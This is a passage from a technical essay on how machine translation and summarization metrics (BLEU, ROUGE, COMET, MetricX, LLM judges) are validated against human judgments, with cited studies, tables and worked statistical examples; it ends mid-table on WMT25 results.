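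The last conclusion rests largely on the WMT contests. Reiter compared ten years of results for translating news between English and German, where one would expect stable correlations between BLEU and human rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German to English, and from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013 for English to German. Some of this variation may come from the human rankings, since the metrics of 2020 agreed better with professional translators than with the official WMT ratings. A developer with a new set of systems still cannot know in advance how well BLEU will agree with human judgments of them.

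Reiter also notes that almost none of the 34 papers measured whether a text was useful to anyone. Only one compared BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people performed a task using the output, and all the correlations it found between the two were low or negative. His review covers papers up to mid-2017, so it provides little evidence about neural systems, and he warned that nobody knew whether BLEU scored them fairly.

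### References that favor literal translations

The references are part of the problem. Human translators often follow the source sentence phrase by phrase, which produces a slightly stilted style known as translationese. A system that translates in the same way will share more n-grams with the reference than one that writes natural German. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested how much this matters by asking linguists to paraphrase the English–German references from the 2019 WMT contest as freely as possible. The same kind of paraphrasing produced the Human P translation.

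They then scored three systems whose quality they knew from human ratings. The first was trained only on sentences paired with human translations. The second added a model that rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third used back-translation, in which developers machine-translate ordinary German text into English and use the resulting pairs as extra training data.

| System | Human rating, 0 to 100 | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
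|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, the worst system gets the highest BLEU score. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranks all three systems in the right order, but by margins of only 0.2 points.

The overall scores fall so far because free paraphrases share few phrases with any system's output, but the remaining matches are more informative. A high BLEU score against a standard reference depends partly on putting "he said" where the translator did. For the contest's winning system, from Facebook, the 4-gram that matched the standard reference most often was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches, counting punctuation marks as words. The most frequent matches with the paraphrased reference included "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" ("7.5 magnitude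 earthquake").

The official contest entries showed a similar pattern. Across all 22, the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.72 with the original reference to 0.79 with its paraphrase. This increase understates the change among the top systems, because any metric can separate very good systems from very bad ones. Human raters put Facebook's system first. Among the seven systems they rated highest, it ranked sixth by BLEU with the original reference and first with the paraphrase.

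BLEU was designed for several references per sentence, but adding a second standard translation gave a correlation of 0.75, no higher than the better reference gave alone. References by translators working in the same style tend to favor the same outputs. Choosing the more accurate reference did not help either, since raters gave the original reference 85.3 for adequacy and its paraphrase 81.8, yet the paraphrase produced the better ranking. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell suspect that the gap in adequacy partly reflects raters' tendency to favor literal translations rather than a real difference in accuracy.

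If natural translations get lower BLEU scores when compared with standard references, researchers may have abandoned good methods because BLEU fell or failed to rise. Callison-Burch and colleagues had made the same point fourteen years earlier about attempts to use grammar and word senses in translation.

### Evidence from summarization

ROUGE's early results were better than BLEU's. Lin compared ROUGE with human scores from the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarization contests. Even a simple manual evaluation there took more than 3,000 hours. For 100-word summaries of single articles, ROUGE-2 with one reference had a system-level correlation with human scores of 0.84 in 2001 and 0.99 in 2002. Correlations were lower for summaries of several articles at once, where ROUGE-L reached only 0.49, 0.62 and 0.50 in three successive years.

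These human scores measured something close to what ROUGE measures. The judges went through a human-written summary unit by unit and estimated how much of each unit's content the system's summary covered. They did not score whether the system's summary was true to the article or read well. The high correlations therefore show that counting shared words is a good substitute for estimating shared content, but they don't show how well it predicts other qualities readers care about.

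Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, tested these other qualities directly. They collected ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (the quality of each sentence) and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). Three experts and five crowd workers rated each one. The following are rank correlations between some of the metrics and the experts' ratings of the systems:

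| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

These conditions favor the metrics, since every article had eleven references and most evaluations use one. Most metrics do worst on coherence, which makes sense because an n-gram count contains almost no information about how one sentence leads to the next.

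The consistency column overstates how well the overlap scores measure consistency. The measure in the last row uses no reference, only how much of a summary the system copied word for word from the article, and it predicts consistency better than any of the four overlap scores above it. A copied sentence can hardly contradict its source. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that metrics based on longer n-grams did well on consistency because most of these systems copied heavily. If so, the correlation would weaken for systems that write in their own words, as current language models usually do.

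Individual systems show how far the scores and the ratings can diverge. The simplest entry, a standard baseline, just copies the first three sentences of the article. Its ROUGE-L score was lower than those of three systems that the experts considered much worse:

| Summary | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.361 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.14 |
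| Bottom-Up | 0.382 | 2.73 | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 0.381 | 2.38 | 4.67 | 3.52 |
| Improve-abs | 0.373 | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.15 |
| Human reference | – | 3.26 | 4.47 | 3.77 |

Fast-abs-rl had been trained partly on ROUGE-L. The last row is the most damaging for ROUGE, because experts rated the references, which are the ideal under that metric, below the article's opening sentences on every quality. The references were bullet points from the news websites, joined into paragraphs. One reference, for an article about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with "click here for the latest manchester united news", and a system would lose points for correctly leaving this out.

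The choice of raters mattered here too. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. The crowd gave the Falcao summary 4.4 for relevance, while the experts gave it 2.3. When a summary repeated the word "camera" three times in a row, the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2, apparently treating a clumsy sentence as a factual problem. The crowd's scores for the four qualities were generally similar, so each worker may have based all four on one overall impression.

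The experts were also an imperfect standard. In their first round, they agreed with each other slightly less than the crowd workers did (agreement coefficients of 0.41 and 0.49). The experts' coefficient rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they saw each other's scores and reconsidered those that were out of line. Some of that increase may reflect corrected mistakes, and some may reflect deference.

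Averaging over more data does not remove a metric's bias. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) uses the SummEval ratings to estimate how metrics would perform on an infinitely large test set. ROUGE, the best of the summarization metrics, would still have an error of 0.221 when comparing systems, and no metric came close to the experts, however few judgments the experts made.

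### Fluent summaries that are false

ROUGE is particularly poor at detecting statements that the article does not support, usually called hallucinations. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, generated by four neural systems. The study counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common as unsupported. By this strict standard, 73 to 79 percent of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. Most of these added information from outside the article, and more than 90 percent of such additions were wrong.

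One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, which gets his party, first name and the result wrong. It still had a higher ROUGE-1 score, 45.7 out of 100, than two other systems' summaries, because any summary of the article would contain words like "London", "mayor" and "Conservative". A correct summary did score highest, at 66.7.

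Over the whole sample, ROUGE correlated only weakly with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness, at 0.16 to 0.20 depending on the variant. Maynez and colleagues also compared the article and the summary using an entailment model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Its correlation with the judgments was 0.43, without using a reference summary.

They then used the entailment model to pick the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. Compared with always using the best single system, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9 to 31.5 percent and lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. A developer who looked only at ROUGE would have rejected the change. Some of the drop was inevitable because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores. Choosing by entailment can also favor poor summaries, because a sentence copied from the article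 always follows from it.

The references were again part of the problem. Each one is the journalist's introductory sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article leaves out. The annotators found unsupported material in 76.9 percent of the references, about as often as in the systems' summaries. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. A system trained to imitate these sentences also learns to add details, but it lacks the journalist's knowledge of the story.

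Large language models made the weakness of such references more obvious. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared models trained on the standard news datasets with OpenAI's GPT-3, which was only instructed to summarize. People clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but ROUGE scored them lower because they did not follow the style of the references, which the trained models had learned and readers did not especially like. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, traced part of the disagreement to the poor quality of the references. When they paid freelance writers for better summaries, raters judged the best model summaries to be about as good as the writers'.

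### What overlap scores are still good for

BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing to compute, and anyone can see where a score comes from. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell could discover the influence of "he said" simply by listing the matching phrases. A neural metric offers no such list. The same text and reference also always produce the same score, provided that everyone splits words and punctuation by the same rules. (Different rules make BLEU scores incomparable, which is why many researchers use a standard program called sacreBLEU.)

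Callison-Burch and colleagues, who criticized BLEU in 2006, still considered it suitable for tracking broad, gradual changes to one system, comparing systems of similar design, and adjusting a system's settings until a better metric was available. The metric's errors are likely to cancel out in these cases. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to look for improvements in aspects of translation that it models poorly.

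Back-translation shows that "one system" should be read narrowly. Adding back-translated data changes the style of the output, so BLEU ranks the old and new versions in the wrong order, even though a developer would naturally consider them versions of the same system. Overlap scores are safest when a change should not affect style, such as a bug fix. They are also good for detecting severe failures. If BLEU falls from 40 to 5 overnight against the same reference, something has almost certainly broken.

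*BLEUBERI* (2025) suggests that better references can make word-overlap scores useful for more tasks. It applies BLEU to chatbot answers to general instructions, well outside the area where Reiter found support for the metric, and uses references written by large language models. BLEU's agreement with human preferences was competitive with that of leading reward models, and it improved with more references, especially from stronger models. The paper also uses BLEU as a training reward.

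This seems to conflict with the finding that extra references did not help in translation. The difference is probably that the two translations shared a style, while good answers to an open question can differ widely in content, so each extra reference adds something new to match. If a count of shared phrases matches human preferences about as often as the reward models do, then either much of human preference is easy to predict from a good example answer, or the reward models have learned less than their size suggests.

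Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, say BLEU is still the most widely used metric for machine translation. They also describe growing scepticism, and note that many translation researchers now disapprove of using automatic metrics without human evaluation. In 2021, Kocmi and other researchers had already advised, "Do not use BLEU". Downie and Moorkens focus on spoken interpreting, where some researchers have adopted translation metrics in the hope of measuring quality quickly. They object that comparing a new translation with an earlier one cannot establish whether the new one suits its purpose and audience.

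Much of the evidence against BLEU came from WMT, which is also running short of human references for computing overlap scores. Where organizers planned to use machine translations as references instead in the 2026 contest, BLEU would give higher scores to translations that resemble another machine's output.

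## How the validity of a metric is measured

Meta-evaluation, the testing of a metric against human judgments, depends on which statistic researchers use and which systems they compare. Suppose that people and a metric each score four translation systems from 0 to 100:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 78 | 72 |
| C | 76 | 74 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

By one standard statistic, this metric agrees with people almost perfectly. By another, it does no better than a coin flip.

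### The main statistics

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x stands for the human scores, y for the metric scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

For the four systems, r is 0.99. D lies far below the others on both scales, so a line from D to the cluster of A, B and C passes close to every point. Pearson correlation uses the size of the differences, so it tests whether a large gap in metric scores means a large gap in quality, which a developer needs to know when monitoring progress.

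Kendall's tau uses only the order of the systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use a version that allows for ties:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T is the number of pairs tied only on the metric, and U is the number tied only on the human score. In the example, the metric and people agree on the order of the three pairs that include D and disagree on the other three, so tau is 0.

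Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the right order, here 50 percent. Without ties it equals (τ + 1)/2, which makes tau easier to interpret. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations, average tau fell from 0.64 to 0.12, which corresponds to a fall in pairwise accuracy from 82 to 56 percent. Tau and pairwise accuracy both test how well a metric identifies the better of two systems.

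Neither of them distinguishes a close call from an obvious one. Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and other researchers introduced in 2024, does so with p-values from a permutation test. For each pair of systems, the test randomly swaps their scores on individual segments many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that favor the first system at least as strongly as the real data do. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, and a value near 1 that the second is. Researchers calculate one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric scores, and then

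soft pairwise accuracy = 1 − average of |p_human − p_metric| over all pairs

Suppose that people favor system A over B only slightly, with a p-value of 0.45. A metric that slightly favors B, with a p-value of 0.60, scores 0.85 for this pair, although plain pairwise accuracy would count it as a full error. A metric that strongly favors B, with a p-value of 0.99, scores only 0.46. The statistic therefore measures whether a metric separates systems with about the same statistical confidence as human judgments do. WMT made it the official system-level measure in 2024. Gao and colleagues consider it a heuristic, because a p-value is neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better.

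Ties cause more trouble with individual outputs. Two translations may both be free of errors, but a neural metric will almost never give them exactly the same score. In 2023, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed tie calibration, which treats two outputs as equal if their metric scores differ by less than a threshold, and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Researchers can then test whether a metric can recognize equally good outputs.

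Researchers also have to decide which outputs to compare with which. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) calculates a correlation among the summaries of each article and then averages over articles. The alternative is to pool all outputs and calculate a single correlation. The results can point in opposite directions, as they do for two metrics in Gao and colleagues' data on Chinese–English translation from 2022:

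| Metric | Correlation among translations of the same segment | Correlation over all translations |
|---|---|---|
| MEE4 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MATESE-QE | 0.22 | 0.47 |

MEE4 is slightly better for choosing among several translations of one sentence, while MATESE-QE is much better for finding the worst translations in a large batch. Preference training compares responses to the same prompt, so the first column is more relevant to it.

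### The range effect

Removing system D from the opening example changes the Pearson correlation from 0.99 to −1, although the metric stays the same. The correlation depends on which systems are compared as well as on the metric, and it tends to be higher when the systems differ widely in quality.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a metric that equals true quality plus random noise. If quality has standard deviation σ across the systems and the noise has standard deviation ν, then

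r = σ / √(σ² + ν²)

Suppose σ is 1 and the correlation is 0.90, so ν is about 0.48. For a group of more similar systems, with σ = 0.25, the same metric has a correlation of 0.25 / √(0.0625 + 0.2346), or about 0.46. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, pairwise accuracy falls from 86 to 65 percent. The metric's typical error is the same in both groups, but the typical difference in quality between systems is only a quarter as large in the second.

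The effect matters because researchers usually validate metrics on a wide range of systems and then use them to compare similar ones. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured it in the results of the 2019 WMT contest. Two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the rest, and removing them changed the Pearson correlations as follows:

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
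|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

ChrF counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, while YiSi-1, ESIM and YiSi-2 use neural networks. BLEU seems nearly as good as YiSi-1 and ESIM when all the systems are included, but it is clearly worse when the outliers are removed. YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source text, detected the worst system but gave no useful information about the order of the others.

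Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. For Gujarati–English, most metrics gave one very poor system too high a score, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Reporting only the second figure would hide a serious error, so it's best to report both.

Researchers need a fixed rule for identifying outliers, or they could remove whichever systems hurt their favorite metric. Mathur and colleagues use only the human scores s:

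MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

They remove a system if z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. For human scores of 40, 70, 72, 73, 74, 75 and 76, the median is 73 and the MAD about 3, so the lowest system has a z of about −11. The more familiar method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, gives only −2.2 and would keep that system at the same cutoff, because the outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

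The organizers of the 2019 contest had suggested that metrics might fail on the best systems in particular, since some correlations fell to zero or below among the top four. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability in small groups of systems at every level of quality. For German–English, the correlation between BLEU and human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. When four systems are almost equally good, chance can determine how both the human judges and the metric rank them.

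Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent summarization papers and found that new systems typically improved on earlier ones by 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. They then calculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems whose metric scores were close. For pairs less than 0.5 points apart on ROUGE-1, the correlation with human rankings was almost zero. A typical published improvement in ROUGE was therefore weak evidence of which system people would prefer.

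Some of the uncertainty was avoidable, because researchers usually validated summarization metrics on only the 100 or so articles that people had judged, out of a full test set of 11,490. On this sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for ROUGE-2's correlation with human judgments ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues calculated the metric scores on the full test set instead, which made such intervals 51 percent narrower on one dataset and 16 percent narrower on another. Most of the remaining noise came from the human ratings.

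### Evidence from thousands of translation systems

A WMT contest has only 10 to 20 systems per language pair, too few for precise conclusions. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used a far larger collection of ratings from Microsoft's own development work. Paid bilingual annotators had given 2.3 million scores to sentences from 4,380 systems. They judged each translation against the source, so they had no reference to bias them, and they rated competing systems on the same sentences. Since the scales of some metrics differ between languages, the study used pairwise accuracy instead of correlation:

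| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a significant human difference |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| COMET-src (no reference) | 83.2% | 95.3% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The top four are neural metrics. All the metrics do better in the right-hand column because it leaves out pairs that people could not reliably separate, and the human ranking of many of those pairs may be wrong. Even in that column, BLEU scored the worse system higher 203 times. The median difference in those cases was 1.3 BLEU points, about the size of the improvements that papers commonly reported. Mathur and colleagues had similarly found that a gain of one or two BLEU points in the 2019 contest was a real improvement about half the time.

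COMET's lead over BLEU was even larger on transcripts of parliamentary discussions than on news, although COMET was trained on human ratings of news translations, which might have given it an unfair advantage on news. On the transcripts, COMET ranked 93.6 percent of 78 pairs correctly and BLEU 61.5 percent.

Using significance tests to ignore differences in metric scores that could easily be due to chance also raised accuracy over all pairs, from 83.4 to 95.1 percent for COMET and from 74.6 to 83.4 percent for BLEU. But the tests left some pairs undecided, and for COMET, people found a significant difference in 17 percent of these.

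Agreement between two metrics is weak evidence that they are right, because metrics often make the same errors. Mathur and colleagues compared the decisions of five metrics and found that more than half of each metric's errors were also made by all the others.

Kocmi and colleagues also looked for signs that Microsoft's developers had been misled by BLEU, which they had used to decide which new models were worth a human evaluation. When an old Microsoft model was compared with a new one, BLEU was the most accurate metric, at 99.4 percent, compared with 98.1 for COMET. When a Microsoft model was compared with another company's system, BLEU's accuracy was only 90.7 percent, while COMET's was 98.4.

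The likely reason is that developers rejected new models with lower BLEU scores before any annotator saw them, so a better model with a lower score could never count as evidence against BLEU. The near-perfect accuracy therefore suggests that Microsoft had discarded models that people would have preferred. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Nobody had human ratings of the rejected models, and the models that passed the BLEU test may be easy for every metric to rank. The same problem arises whenever a metric is validated on systems it helped to choose.

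### When a metric beats a human study

In the 2020 WMT contest, the first human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better, but a second agreed with them. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* explains how this can happen by treating human ratings as correct on average but noisy, and metrics as biased but steady.

An example shows the trade-off. Individual ratings in the 2019 contest had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With n independent ratings per system, the difference between two averages then has a standard error of 29 × √(2/n), which is 4.1 points for 100 ratings and 1.7 points for 600. Suppose that a metric on the same scale underestimates the better system's lead by one point, and that the test set is large enough to remove its random noise. The chances of choosing the better system are then:

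| True lead | People, 100 ratings per system | People, 600 ratings per system | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 points | 55% | 62% | 0% |

When one system leads by two points, the metric always ranks the systems correctly because its bias is smaller than the lead. The human studies will sometimes rank them incorrectly by chance.

The paper estimated these errors for 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English. With an unlimited test set, BERTScore would choose the wrong system for 8.6 percent of the pairs, about as often as a human study with 600 ratings per system. BLEU would be wrong for 12.7 percent. Even an ideal annotator, who always gave a translation its exact average human score, would need about 300 ratings to match BERTScore, because the quality of a system's translations varies from sentence to sentence. This annotator would need at least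 10,000 ratings to reliably detect a one-point difference between systems. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart.

The paper also argues that metrics have an advantage when systems are close in quality, because BERTScore found a significant difference in more than half of the pairs where people did not. But significance only means that the metric would probably rank the same system higher on another test set. In the table, the metric is as consistent about the half-point lead as about the two-point lead, but it is wrong about the half-point lead every time. As the true difference shrinks, its ranking depends more on its bias. If that bias is equally likely to favor either system, the accuracy of both the metric and a human study approaches 50 percent over many close pairs, so the metric's advantage in accuracy fades even though its results still look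 precise.

All these estimates assume that human ratings are unbiased. The ratings came from researchers and crowd workers, so the figure of 600 measures how well BERTScore predicts their average opinion. A comparison with professional translators could give a different result.

### Flaws in the tests

A meta-evaluation can also rank a metric highly for the wrong reason. Perrella and other researchers addressed this in 2024 with sentinel metrics, which deliberately lack information needed to judge a translation, so a test that ranks one of them highly must be flawed. Random scores provide another check. Gao and colleagues' results for English–Chinese in 2023 include a random baseline called Random-sysname, which reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.60 with only 15 systems to rank, so a value at that level may be due to chance.

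*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) deals with a flaw that affects good metrics too, the range effect applied to two qualities at once. The total MQM penalty combines adequacy and fluency errors. If the systems being compared differ mainly in adequacy, the human ranking mostly follows adequacy, and metrics sensitive to adequacy will rank highest. A different mix of systems could favor metrics sensitive to fluency.

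Their measure of the balance is

β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

where σ_a² and σ_f² are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency penalties. Take four systems with adequacy penalties of 1, 3, 1 and 3 and fluency penalties of 1, 1, 2 and 2. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so β is 0.8 and adequacy dominates.

To change the balance, Shayegh and Kazemi give the systems unequal weights. When they calculate soft pairwise accuracy, they weight each pair by the product of its two systems' weights. Many sets of weights could produce the desired β, so their algorithm finds the one closest to equal weighting. In the example, an equal balance (β = 0.5) requires weights of about 0.47 for each of the two systems with an adequacy penalty of 1, and 0.03 for each of the others. This reduces the effective number of systems, 1/Σw², from 4 to 2.3.

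An earlier method adjusted the balance by adding artificial systems, but Shayegh and Kazemi found that these were unrepresentative of real ones. Reweighting uses only real systems, but it can't determine which balance is right. A lawyer would want a metric chosen with a high β for the German contract, while the publisher of a novel might want one chosen with a lower β.

### Correcting a metric with human ratings

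So far, the metric has been a replacement for human ratings. Prediction-powered evaluation uses it to get more out of a small number of them. Annotators rate both systems' outputs on L randomly chosen segments, and the metric scores those and U further segments. Gao and colleagues estimate the true difference between the systems as

δ̂ = λ × F̄_U + (Ȳ_L − λ × F̄_L)

Ȳ_L is the average human difference on the rated segments, F̄_L is the average metric difference on those segments, and F̄_U is the average metric difference on the unrated ones. λ sets how much weight the metric gets, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human ratings. The metric's bias is the same on average in both groups of segments and cancels out, so for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is poor.

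Suppose annotators rate 100 segments, and the metric scores those and 900 others. On the rated segments, system 1 leads by 2 points in the human ratings and by 5 in the metric scores. On the unrated segments, it leads by 4 in the metric scores. The rated segments seem to have slightly favored system 1, so its lead in the human ratings needs a small downward correction.

The λ that gives the smallest variance is

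λ* = Cov(Y₁ − Y₂, F₁ − F₂) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(F₁ − F₂))

If the human and metric differences both have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at 0.4, then λ* is 0.36. The estimate is 0.36 × 4 + (2 − 0.36 × 5) = 1.64 points. Its standard error is 1.85, compared with 2.00 for the human ratings alone. With λ = 1, the standard error would rise to 2.29, because the full correction would add more noise from the metric than it removes from the human ratings.

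In general, the metric reduces the variance by U/(L + U) × r², where r is the correlation between human and metric differences on individual segments. With many unrated segments, this is close to r², which is also the share of human ratings that the metric saves. The sign of r does not matter, so even a metric that is usually wrong can save some human ratings. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied a related idea in 2018 to estimate the quality of a single system.

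Gao and colleagues calculated the average saving over all pairs of systems in several WMT datasets:

| Dataset | Best metric | Saving with the best metric | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |

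These savings are small even for metrics with excellent system-level correlations. One version of MetricX had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with human scores over the Chinese–English systems but saved only 6.4 percent of the ratings. Averaging and the wide range of systems raise that correlation, but the saving depends on how well the metric predicts the difference between people's scores for two systems on each segment, which is much harder.

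With very few ratings, the method can also find false differences too often. In simulations with 20 rated segments and no true difference between the systems, the standard test found a significant difference up to 12.3 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. A permutation test stayed close to 5 percent.

Having annotators rate both systems on the same segments can save more ratings than using a metric does. Without MetricX, the English–German comparison would need about 18 percent more ratings for the same precision. If annotators rated the two systems on different segments, it would need 128 percent more.

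## Learned metrics and LLM judges

Word-overlap metrics give a good translation a lower score if its wording differs from the reference. Researchers have tried to fix this with learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on thousands of past human ratings to predict how people would rate a text. More recently, they have also used LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) that are prompted for a rating and rely on their general training to give one.

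### How developers train a metric

BLEURT, which Google researchers released in 2020, scores a translation by comparing it with a reference. A neural network converts the two texts together into a list of numbers, and a final layer calculates the score from that list. Because human ratings are scarce, the developers first trained the network on millions of artificially altered Wikipedia sentences, using existing scores such as BLEU as some of the labels, and then on human ratings.

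COMET, released the same year by the translation company Unbabel, also uses the source text. Its network turns the source, the translation and the reference each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Real embeddings have about a thousand numbers, but this example uses two. If the translation's embedding is (0.9, 0.2) and the reference's is (0.8, 0.4), COMET calculates the absolute differences (0.1, 0.2) and the products (0.72, 0.08). It does the same for the translation and the source, and a smaller network converts the results into a score. A paraphrase can score well because its embedding may be close to the reference's even if they share few words.

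CometKiwi, the version for quality estimation, reads the translation together with the source, much as BLEURT reads it together with the reference.

Training usually minimizes the mean squared error

L = (1/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where f(xᵢ) is the metric's score for example i and yᵢ is the human score. For any one input x, the expected error has two parts:

E[(f(x) − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (f(x) − E[Y])²

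The first part is the disagreement among raters, which training cannot change. The second is zero when the metric predicts the average rating. If three raters give a translation 90, 80 and 40, the best prediction is their average, 70, even if the translation deserves a different score. A metric trained on ratings from people who undervalue free paraphrases, as the crowd workers of 2020 did, will therefore learn to undervalue them too.

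MetricX, Google's series of metrics, combines several kinds of rating. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe a version built from Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the part that writes text with a layer that outputs one number. The input contains the source, the translation, the names of both languages, a reference if there is one, and a label for the type of score to predict (MQM or ESA).

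Training has two stages. The first uses standardized direct-assessment scores from 2015 to 2023, mostly from non-experts. The second mixes equal amounts of direct-assessment and MQM scores, with the direct-assessment scores converted to the MQM scale of 0 to 25. Some second-stage examples include a reference and others do not, so one model can handle both cases. The training data also includes artificial examples of bad translations that are rare in the WMT data, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

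The type of rating used for training affected the results. A version trained only on direct assessments had an accuracy of 50.4 percent on English–German segments from 2024, which professionals annotated with MQM. Training only on MQM gave 54.7 percent, and the two-stage mixture gave 55.7 percent. For ranking systems in the nine language pairs with ESA ratings, however, direct assessments alone worked slightly better than MQM alone (87.7 versus 86.5 percent). Juraska and colleagues ran each setup only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

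Developers can train metrics for summaries in the same way. The SEAHORSE dataset, released in 2023, contains about 96,000 summaries in six languages, with human ratings for six qualities. One quality is attribution, meaning whether the article supports the summary. ROUGE measures this poorly.

### How prompted judges work

GEMBA, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, requires no training on human ratings. It gives a language model the source and the translation, with or without a reference, and prompts it for a score from 0 to 100. A later version, GEMBA-MQM, has the model list errors and their severity, then calculates the score from those errors.

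Listing errors makes a score easier to check but uses more tokens. For their WMT26 entry, described in *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score each segment with its reasoning mode off, without identifying errors or explaining the score. To save tokens, they submitted up to 20 segments from the same translation system at once. Scoring the official test data took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens.

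They chose the prompt and model with ROC analysis, which tests how well a score separates good translations from bad ones at every threshold. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen good translation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. If two good translations score 90 and 70 and two bad ones score 80 and 40, the good one scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75.

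Deciding which translations can be published without checking requires a specific threshold, so a high area under the curve is not enough. The best threshold on old data might be wrong for WMT26, which used a new human annotation method. Garland and Berger therefore looked for a prompt whose accuracy changed little when they moved the threshold, even if another prompt had slightly higher peak accuracy.

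### Results from WMT22 to WMT25

The results paper for the 2022 metrics contest, subtitled "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust", compared metrics with professional MQM ratings in four domains and found that learned metrics clearly beat overlap scores. A year later, Kocmi and Federmann found that GEMBA ranked the same systems even more accurately than the trained metrics.

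The results for 2025 were much less favorable to trained metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 scoring programs. These are some of the averages for the 14 language pairs with references, using soft pairwise accuracy for systems and pairwise accuracy with tie calibration for segments:

| Program | Type | Systems | Segments |
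|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
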